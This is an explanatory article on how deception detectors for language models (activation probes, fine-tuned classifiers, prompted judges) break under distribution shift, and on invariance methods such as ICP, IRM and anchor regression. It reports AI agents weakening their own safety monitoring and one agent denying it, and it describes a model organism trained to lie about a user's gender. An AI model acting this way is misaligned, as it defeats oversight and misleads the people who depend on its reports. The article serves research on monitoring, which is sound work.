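# Building deception and misbehaviour detectors that hold up under distribution shift

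## What deception detectors read and how their inputs change

A deception detector is a classifier that scores the likelihood that a language model is deceiving the people who use or oversee it. Some detectors use the text the model writes, and others use the numbers it computes while writing. Researchers build detectors to audit models and monitor them in use. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and that one agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

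Developers train a detector on examples they can collect and label, usually from a few models, a stock of prompts and a handful of tasks, and then apply it elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. Detectors that score almost perfectly before a shift often do much worse after it. The Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI control and alignment, lists as an open problem how to argue that a lie detector developed in one context, or on current models, will work on future ones. One proposed remedy is to train the detector on data from several settings and make it keep only the signals that stay valid in all of them.

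### Kinds of detector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. The model that produces the activations is called the subject model.

Many probes are logistic regressions. Let h be an activation, and let the label y be 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one. The probe computes

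P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the w and b that make the labels in the training data most probable. A cruder probe needs no optimization at all. It takes the mean activation of the deceptive examples and subtracts the mean of the honest ones:

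w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest).

The score of a new activation h is w·h, and any score above a chosen threshold counts as deceptive. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a reason to use the difference of means for w instead of fitting it by logistic regression. A model may represent truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. In the paper's experiments, the difference-of-means probe generalized about as well as the alternatives.

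An answer has many tokens, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the average, the last token or the highest score.

A fine-tuned text classifier does not use the subject model's activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built one by replacing a language model's next-token prediction layer with a linear classification layer and training the whole network on labelled examples. A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf language model given instructions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) gave GPT-5.5 Pro the transcript of a conversation, including the subject model's written reasoning, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the subject model was lying. They counted ratings of 8 and above as lies. They withheld the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede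 a conversation) so that the judge could not check whether someone had told the subject model to lie.

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models on one task, spotting conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models. They needed only about a millionth of the compute, because the subject model had already computed the activations. The largest prompted models ranked the conversations best. Training across several settings is a remedy for distribution shift only in probes and fine-tuned classifiers, because prompted models aren't trained on labelled examples for the task.

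### Lies, deception and misbehaviour

Here, a lie is a statement the model makes while believing it to be false. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement, but many studies of language models drop this condition. An honest mistake is not a lie under either definition. Cooney and colleagues created a clear example of lying by training a model to believe that its user is female and to hide that belief. When a user asked for a French translation, the model reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word forms. When a user asked about gender directly, it reasoned that it knew the answer and should deny it, then wrote that it had no such information. A model that researchers deliberately train to show a known bad behaviour, like this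 one, is called a model organism.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a model's belief, and some define lying by a different standard. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's statements with what the default assistant would say. By that standard, a model told to play a conspiracy theorist lies when it writes that the Moon landing was faked.

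A person can deceive without saying anything false. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. A probe that has learned to separate true statements from false ones would not be expected to flag her answer. A model does something similar when it summarizes only the favourable evidence. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive outputs and found that all of them test fabrication, 18% test the omission of relevant facts, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

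Misbehaviour is broader still and covers any harmful or forbidden conduct. OpenAI's agents misbehaved when they weakened the monitoring, whether or not one of them lied about it afterwards. Strategic deception is narrower than deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors, as well as falsehoods that a model states knowingly but without deceptive intent. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Most detectors therefore learn from something easier to label, so using them to detect strategic deception is itself a distribution shift.

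Training examples also differ in where their text comes from. The subject model writes on-policy text itself, under the conditions being studied. Off-policy text comes from another source, or from the same model under other conditions, and researchers feed it to the subject model to record the activations. This gives them tight control, because they can use the same sentence as both an honest and a deceptive example. But the subject model might never have written that text in that situation, whereas a deployed monitor mostly reads text the model did write.

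The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of language models trained to answer questions about activations, reports that replacing web text with the subject model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised a benchmark score only from 0.244 to 0.274. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that replaying a conversation produced by another model changed activations in much the same way as a live conversation.

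### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as deceptive. AUROC measures how well the scores separate lies from honest answers, independent of any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

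Balanced accuracy is the mean of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers, and it depends on the threshold. A detector that flags everything, or nothing, gets 0.5. An operator with limited time for false alarms will care more about the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as the share of lies caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of honest answers trigger an alarm.

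A detector can rank well and still have a useless threshold. Suppose one with a threshold of 0.5 moves to a new setting and produces these scores:

| Answers | Scores |
|---|---|
| Four honest answers | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.32 |
| Four lies | 0.28, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 |

The lie scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairings of a lie with an honest answer, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. But no score reaches the 0.5 threshold, so the detector flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 would catch all four lies with one false alarm, for a balanced accuracy of 0.88. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples from the new setting.

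Probes with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at a fixed threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on multiple-choice questions that a model answers wrongly when the context is harmful. At one layer, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 and difference of means had 0.62, but at a threshold of 0.5, logistic regression flagged 96% of the lies and difference of means flagged none. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary, harmless answers. On their model organisms, one probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which is close to chance.

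A detector can rank examples well and still miss many positives at a low false positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On their test datasets, at a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught at most 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%.

A bad threshold is a less serious fault than a collapse in AUROC, because a few labelled examples can correct it. When AUROC collapses, the detector's scores no longer separate deceptive from honest examples, and the fix depends on how that separation was lost.

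### Three ways the data can shift

Sometimes the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same. If x is the whole input and y is the label, P(x) changes while P(y | x) does not. For example, a lie detector might average a probe's score over all tokens, having been trained on one-sentence answers. A ten-token lie that scores 2 on every token averages 2, but if the same lie appears in a 1,000-token answer whose other tokens all score 0, the average drops to 0.02. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and picking out the highest-scoring tokens worked better than averaging. The natural fixes are to widen the coverage of the training data or to find a better way of combining tokens.

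Detectors can also fail by learning a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. Marks and Tegmark measured one such feature, the probability of a statement's text. For statements that place a city in a country, the correlation between truth and the log probability assigned by the model LLaMA-2-70B was 0.85. For the same statements with "not" inserted, it was −0.63, because the model still favours "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A lie detector that had learned to flag improbable text would do well on the plain statements but misclassify many of the negated ones. Fixing this requires training data that includes cases where the feature does not match the label, which more plain statements would not provide.

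Detectors can also learn to recognize instructions to deceive rather than deception itself. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on pairs of examples with identical assistant answers, where only the system prompt made one honest and the other deceptive. On a fresh dataset of the same design, four of the five probes scored above 0.95 AUROC. On role-play scenarios, where the content of the answer makes it deceptive, the best probe reached 0.706. The probes may well have learned to recognize the instruction. However, a similar probe on a larger model had done far better on the role-play data, so model size could explain part of the gap.

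The hardest case is a concept that the model encodes differently in the new setting. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions in Google's Gemma 3 27B. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the regression classified false answers as factual. This could be because the regression had learned a spurious feature, which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data, to find a direction that separated the answers in both conditions.

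The new direction still reversed over two longer conversations, one about the model's own consciousness and one in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The reversal affected answers to questions on the conversation's topic, while answers to general questions mostly kept their positions along the direction. By the end of such a conversation, a lie detector built on this direction would pass false claims on the topic and flag true ones. Unless a more stable direction exists, no fixed w can classify these claims correctly both early and late in the conversation, and the detector needs labelled data from the new context or a way to take the context into account.

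A detector's AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a spurious feature's correlation with the label has reversed or because the model encodes deception differently in the new setting, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. In the first case, the activations may also contain an invariant predictor, one whose relation to the label is the same in every setting, which better training could isolate. Such a predictor may not exist if the encoding has changed.

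### Environments

An environment is a group of examples collected under one set of conditions. For a lie detector, environments can differ in the system prompt, the task, how the lie comes about, or the kind of lie. Von Klinski and colleagues varied the system prompt, using 15 personas that ranged from a flat-earther to a medieval physician. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests probes across instructed and spontaneous lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) covers 16 types of deception, including bluff, concealment and partial truth, using pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

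A detector could also be trained on data from several subject models. *Rift* (2026) points out that activations from different model families differ in length and coordinates, so a probe needs them converted to a shared representation before it can pool them. Text classifiers don't need this step.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the examples and minimizes the average error. Training for invariance keeps track of which environment each example came from and favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls invariance the natural goal when environments change incidental correlations but leave the causal rule alone, and good performance on the worst group the natural goal when environments are subgroups whose proportions may change in use. *Robust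 Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes invariance as a proxy for causality, on the grounds that features which cause the label should keep working when conditions change.

What differs between environments matters more than how many there are. Even with sixteen types of deception, if a dishonest system prompt accompanies the deceptive examples in every one, the prompt is as stable a signal as the deception, and a method that keeps stable signals will keep both. The method can only identify the prompt as spurious if some environment contains lies without such a prompt or honest answers with one.

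Developers can add environments of this kind only for features they already suspect. Cooney and colleagues also note that nobody has examples of the case that may matter most, a highly capable model with goals its developers did not intend. The question is therefore whether a detector trained across the environments researchers can collect will work in one that nobody collected.

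## Invariant causal prediction: the theory and its guarantee

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical method that compares data from several environments to find the direct causes of a quantity of interest. ICP gives a precise reason to expect some predictors to keep working in environments where no data was collected, and a guarantee about the variables it selects. Both depend on assumptions about how the environments differ.

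### The invariance assumption

ICP starts from a list of measured variables X1, ..., Xp and a target Y, which for a detector would be the label. The theory describes the data with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random noise term. An intervention changes one or more of these functions. Environments are versions of the same model under different interventions, and users of ICP don't need to know which variables the interventions affected.

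The central assumption is that some set S* of the variables satisfies the same equation in every environment:

Y = μ + γ·X(S*) + ε.

Here X(S*) is the vector of variables in S*. The constant μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every environment, and ε must be independent of the variables in S*. The distribution of those variables may change in any way. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y satisfy these conditions if no environment intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. An intervention on a cause changes the inputs to the equation for Y but not the equation itself. A set that includes an effect of Y has no such guarantee, because an intervention can make the effect a noisier or cleaner copy of Y.

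For a detector, changing the definition of a lie would be an intervention on Y. If one dataset labels lies by the standard of von Klinski and colleagues and another by what the model believes, treating the two as environments breaks the assumption. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test for such cases, which accepts a set of variables if it is invariant in all but a few environments. The user must supply a limit on how many environments are affected.

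### The procedure and the guarantee

ICP has two steps:

1. For every subset S of the variables, including the empty set, test whether the relation between S and Y is the same in all environments.
2. Return the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

The faster of the paper's two tests fits one linear regression of Y on S to the pooled data and computes the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y. It rejects S if the mean or the variance of the residuals differs significantly between environments.

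Let Ŝ be the set that ICP returns and α the significance level, which is the highest rate at which the test rejects a subset that is truly invariant. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is short. If S* passes its test, it is one of the sets intersected to form Ŝ, so Ŝ cannot contain anything outside S*. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, so Ŝ is contained in S* with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if there are thousands of subsets, because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*, and wrongly accepting other subsets can only make the intersection smaller.

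The guarantee only limits false inclusions, so an empty result always satisfies it. With a single environment, ICP has nothing to compare and returns the empty set. With unlimited data, adding environments never shrinks the set of causes that ICP can identify and may enlarge it. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify every direct cause if, for each variable other than Y, some environment includes an effective intervention on that variable alone.

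In their simulations across 100 settings, ICP kept the rate of false inclusions at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

### A worked example

Suppose X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

Y = X1 + ε, X2 = Y + η.

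All variables have mean zero, ε has variance 1 and η has variance t². In environment A, the variance of X1 is 1 and t² is 1. In environment B, both are 4. With unlimited data, the four possible subsets give these results:

| Variables used | Environment A | Environment B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | No |
| X1 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 1 | Yes |
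| X2 | Coefficient 2/3 | Coefficient 5/9 | No |
| X1 and X2 | Coefficients 1/2 and 1/2 | Coefficients 4/5 and 1/5 | No |

When a regression uses both variables, X2 gets the weight 1/(1 + t²), which falls as X2 becomes a noisier copy of Y. Only {X1} passes, so ICP returns X1.

Now suppose the predictor moves to an environment where t² is 100. A predictor with weights b1 and b2 has the mean squared error

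(1 − b1 − b2)²·Var(X1) + (1 − b2)² + b2²·t².

For the predictor fitted on A, this is 0 + 0.25 + 25 = 25.25. The table compares that predictor with the X1 predictor and with one trained in the ordinary way on equal amounts of data from A and B, which has weights of 5/7 and 2/7.

| Predictor | Error in A | Error in B | Error at t² = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A | 0.50 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| Fitted on A and B pooled | 0.59 | 0.84 | 8.67 |
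| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pooled predictor beats the X1 predictor in both training environments, so a developer who compared them on held-out data from A and B would pick the pooled one. That choice would be right as long as t² stayed below 6.

ICP succeeds here because the variance of X1 happens to differ between the environments. If it were 1 in both and only t² changed, Y would have the same distribution in both environments, and the empty set would pass the test along with {X1}. These sets share no variable, so ICP would return nothing, even though X1 would still be the cause of Y. A formula in Thams's thesis, *Causality and Distribution Shift* (2022), explains this result. ICP can identify a direct cause of Y only if the environments act directly on that cause, or on another direct or indirect cause of Y that the first one directly influences. Environments that act only on an effect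 of Y, such as X2, do not meet this condition.

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) replaces the intersection with a rule better suited to prediction, which selects the subset with the smallest validation error among those that pass. When only t² changes, this rule selects {X1}, whereas ICP returns nothing. But when only the variance of X1 changes and t² stays at 1, {X1, X2} also passes, and the rule selects it because its error is 0.5, compared with 1 for {X1}. If t² later rises to 100, the error of {X1, X2} rises to 25.25.

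### Causal predictors and worst-case risk

In the example, if a predictor gives X2 any weight, its error grows without limit as t² grows. If it gives X2 no weight but gives X1 a weight other than 1, its error grows with the variance of X1. Only a weight of 1 on X1 and 0 on X2 keeps the error bounded under every such change. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove more generally that the best predictor based on an invariant set S* alone has the smallest possible worst-case error over all distributions in which Y has the same relation to S* as it had in training.

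The theorem requires the relation to hold in the new environment too, which cannot be confirmed from training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but doubt that anything useful can be said about unseen environments without a similar one.

The predictor with the best worst-case performance need not have the best average performance. Consider a model in which the coefficient of a variable caused by Y is drawn at random for each environment. If the coefficients average zero, using only the invariant variables beats pooling on average over new environments. If they don't, the proof requires them to vary enough between environments. A spurious feature may therefore be worth keeping if its correlation with Y usually has the same sign.

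Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a more familiar example in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. A classifier must distinguish cows from camels, and the background matches the animal, grass for cows and sand for camels, in 95% of the photographs in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background, which helps if the match reverses completely but can lose accuracy wherever the background matches more than half the time. Worst-case performance may be the right standard when the monitored model might exploit the monitor's weaknesses, but the loss of accuracy could be too great for a monitor that reads ordinary traffic.

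### Shifts of bounded size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise between least squares and the causal predictor. When the anchor variable is simply a label for the environment, their method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

W(b) + γ·B(b).

W(b) is the average squared distance of the residuals from the mean residual of their own environment, and B(b) is the average of the squared environment means. At γ = 1, the sum W(b) + γB(b) is the mean squared error. Larger values of γ penalize predictors that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. In a linear model, the sum equals the worst-case error over shifts up to a size set by γ, in the directions in which the training environments differ.

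In their example, a hidden variable H influences both X and Y:

X = shift + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms have variance 1, and the shift is +1 or −1 in training. The causal coefficient of X is 1, least squares gives 5/3, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 9/7. The equations imply these errors:

| Size of shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
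|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the smallest worst-case error for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. The causal coefficient does better than anchor regression only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. Its advantage also depends on where the shift occurs. In a second example, the shift acts on the hidden variable instead of X, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues find that the causal coefficient does worse than both alternatives at every shift size.

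Anchor regression uses only differences in means. In the earlier example with X1 and X2, every mean is zero in both environments, so B(b) is zero for any b and the method returns the pooled predictor for every γ. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) extends anchor regression to differences in variance with a method called DRIG. DRIG minimises the error in the easiest environment plus γ times the average amount by which the environments exceed that error. With γ = 10 and equal weight on A and B, the coefficients in the earlier example become 16/17 and 1/17. The errors are then 0.89 in A, 0.90 in B and 1.23 at t² = 100. Compared with X1 alone, DRIG predicts better in the training environments but gives slightly less protection against extreme shifts.

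### Applying ICP to activations

A detector's label is usually binary, and *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends ICP to binary and categorical targets with the same kind of guarantee. On roughly ten real datasets, however, the extended method often returned the empty set, because either every subset passed the test or none did.

If researchers balance a lie-detection dataset so that half the answers in every environment are lies, the label has the same distribution everywhere. The empty set is then invariant, so ICP will almost certainly return it, regardless of what the activations contain. If researchers instead vary the rate of lies across environments, they intervene on the label, which the assumption forbids.

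The second case also shows that ICP's criterion is stricter than a detector needs. Suppose a signal appears in 90% of lies and 10% of honest answers in every environment. If half the answers in an environment are lies, an answer with the signal is a lie 90% of the time. If 1% are lies, it is a lie about 8% of the time. ICP would reject the signal because the probability of a lie given the signal differs between the two environments. But the signal's AUROC is the same in both, and the detector may need only a new threshold.

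Whether activations cause the label depends on how researchers produce the data:

- For instructed lies, researchers choose the label first and write a prompt to match, so the activations are effects of that choice.
- When a model writes freely and a judge labels the result, the activations that produced the text are among the causes of the label.
- When researchers feed a model statements that they have checked against a reference source, the statement influences both the activations and the label, and neither causes the other.

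Only the second arrangement resembles the relation between X1 and Y. Even in that arrangement, a judge who also considers why the model wrote the text may use information that the recorded activations lack. In the first arrangement, every coordinate is like X2, so there is no cause for ICP to find. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues expect that in such cases a shift in the predictors will change how the label relates to them.

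Testing every subset is also infeasible for activations. Peters and colleagues tested all 8,192 subsets of 13 variables in a study of educational attainment, and 1,565 passed. An activation with 4,096 coordinates has 2^4096 subsets, a number with 1,234 digits. For an experiment on 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues used a standard regression method to pick ten candidate causes for each target gene, then tested subsets of at most three. This shortcut is safe only if the true causes are few and are among the ten candidates, and we have no reason to expect this of an activation's coordinates.

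Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any useful invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models with two environments when the variances and covariances are known exactly, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and they also propose an estimator that finds the causal solution with a manageable amount of computation when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure.

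Even with a faster search, ICP would be choosing among the wrong variables. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) points out that structural causal models assume someone has already identified the variables. Real observations such as images usually do not come in that form, and neither do activations. A probe combines many coordinates, whereas ICP accepts or rejects each one separately.

In the example with X1 and X2, suppose the researcher records only their sum, U = X1 + X2, and their difference, V = X1 − X2. The best coefficient for U alone is 1/2 in A and 3/7 in B, and for V alone it is −1/2 in A and −1/5 in B. Using both gives the same predictions as using X1 and X2 together, and those predictions also change between environments. The empty set fails as before. No subset passes, so ICP finds nothing, although (U + V)/2 equals X1 and predicts Y equally well in both environments.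 Finding it requires a method that can learn combinations of the recorded variables, which invariant risk minimization (IRM) attempts to do.

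## Invariant risk minimization and the proofs of where it fails

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method, IRM, in which a model learns a representation, meaning a set of features computed from the raw input. A single classifier on top of those features must be the best possible one in every environment. Later proofs show that IRM can need a very large number of environments, and that its practical version can do worse than ordinary training.

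### The objective and the practical penalty

Let Φ be the representation, w the classifier on top of it, and R_e(w∘Φ) their average loss in environment e. IRM solves a problem with two levels:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

For squared error and logistic loss, the constraint means that the expected label given the features, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every environment where the value h occurs. ICP also requires the noise around that expectation to have the same distribution everywhere, and IRM does not. Both methods reject a signal if a change in the rate of lies alters the probability of a lie given the signal. But a balanced dataset does not bias IRM towards a constant predictor, because IRM picks the invariant predictor with the lowest loss and a constant predictor has a high loss.

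Checking the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier in each environment for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this with an approximation called IRMv1. They let Φ output the prediction itself, multiply it by a dummy scale w, and fix w at 1. The objective becomes

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is nonzero if making every prediction slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in environment e. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

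With squared loss, the derivative is 2·E[(Φ − Y)·Φ]. This is easy to compute for the earlier example, where Y = X1 + ε and X2 = Y + η. The noise ε has variance 1 in both environments. X1 and η each have variance 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B.

- The X1 predictor has error −ε, which is independent of X1, so the derivative and the penalty are 0 in both environments.
- The predictor with weights (1/2, 1/2) outputs X1 + ε/2 + η/2, and its error is (η − ε)/2. The derivative is (t² − 1)/2, where t² is the variance of η. This is 0 in A and 1.5 in B, so the penalty is 0 in A and 2.25 in B. Shrinking every prediction by 14% would minimize its error in B.

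| Predictor | Error in A | Error in B | Penalty in A | Penalty in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A, weights (1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Fitted on A and B pooled, weights (5/7, 2/7) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always zero | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two predictors have the only weights that make both penalties zero, and the X1 predictor has the lower error of the two. IRMv1 therefore approaches the X1 predictor as λ grows. But the pooled predictor's penalty is so small that the X1 predictor has a lower IRMv1 loss only once λ exceeds about 4.8.

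IRMv1 still finds X1 if the researcher records only the sum and difference of X1 and X2, because the penalty depends only on the predictions. It also finds X1 when only t² changes between environments. ICP returns nothing in either case.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each environment in three steps:

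1. Label digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25, so that a classifier reading the shape perfectly would be right 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red or green to match the final label, with a mismatch rate of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, and then the relation reverses.

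| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 recovered most of the accuracy available from shape alone, using two training environments that differed only in how often the colour matched the label. But its settings were chosen using test data. *Fishr* (2021) gives those settings, which came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,257. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues picked the trial with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily.

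Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss and 100 random settings. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training, but the setting that looked best on the training environments did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting zero. A developer without labelled data from the test environment would have had to choose a setting based on the training environments.

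### Related objectives

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize differences in the loss itself. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

Σ_e R_e + β·Var(R_1, ..., R_m),

where m is the number of environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with X1 and X2, the X1 predictor is the only linear one with equal errors in A and B, so V-REx approaches it as β grows. On Colored MNIST, with the settings chosen for IRMv1, V-REx reached 68.7% in the test environment.

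V-REx fails when some environments are inherently noisier than others. If ε had variance 4 in B, the X1 predictor would have errors of 1 and 4, and V-REx would penalize it for noise that no predictor can remove. The IRMv1 penalty would still be zero. For detectors, this could happen if annotators labelled one dataset less reliably than another.

GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the worst group:

minimize over θ: max_g R_g(θ).

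Here θ stands for the model's parameters and g for a group of training examples. In the two-variable example, with A and B as the groups, GroupDRO returns the predictor fitted on B alone, with weights (4/5, 1/5). At t² = 100, this predictor's error is 4.64, compared with 8.67 for the pooled predictor and 1 for the X1 predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, solutions of such worst-case objectives are also stationary points of some weighted average of the training losses, so GroupDRO does not specifically favour dropping a feature that helps in every training environment. Krueger and colleagues measured 22.3% for GroupDRO in the Colored MNIST test environment.

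Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead define each group by a combination of the label and a known spurious attribute, such as waterbirds photographed against a land background. For a lie detector, one group could be lies told without an instruction to lie. GroupDRO then protects accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails, provided that someone has identified the shortcut and collected such cases.

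Domain-adversarial training, from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, tries to remove all information about the environment from the features. One network computes the features, a second predicts the label from them, and a third tries to guess the environment. The first two minimize, and the third maximizes,

L_label − λ·L_environment,

where the two terms are the losses of the label predictor and the environment classifier. A gradient reversal layer reverses the environment classifier's training signal before it reaches the feature network, which therefore learns features that make the environment hard to guess.

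Making features have the same distribution in every environment can remove the wrong information, because the variance of X1 differs between A and B and so X1 helps to identify the environment. Arjovsky and colleagues describe another failure, in which half the examples are positive in one environment and 90% in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must flag the same share of examples in both. A lie detector that flags half the answers when 90% are lies can be right at most 60% of the time.

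### How many environments the linear case needs

A linear representation of rank r keeps r independent combinations of its d inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if such a representation is invariant across at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments, it is invariant across all environments. With 4,096 inputs, that number is 8,191 for r = 1 and 2,050 for r = 2,048. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

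Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that nothing in this theorem determines which rank the objective will choose. They analyse a classification model in which they can calculate the solution. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. There are two kinds of feature, both Gaussian:

- invariant features with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment;
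- d_e spurious features with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which may change between environments.

The recorded input is a linear mixture of these features that loses no information, and the amount of data is unlimited. With E training environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove two results:

1. If E > d_e, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features, apart from degenerate cases.
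2. If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

The second proof constructs a combination of spurious features that appears stable. The best weight on a Gaussian feature is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. Making that ratio the same in every environment means solving E linear equations in d_e unknowns, which have a solution when E is at most d_e.

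Suppose a lie detector can use two spurious features, Z1 and Z2, each with variance 1. Honest answers have the opposite means to lies.

| Environment | Mean of Z1 for lies | Mean of Z2 for lies | Mean of Z1 + Z2 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| New environment | −2 | −2 | −4 |

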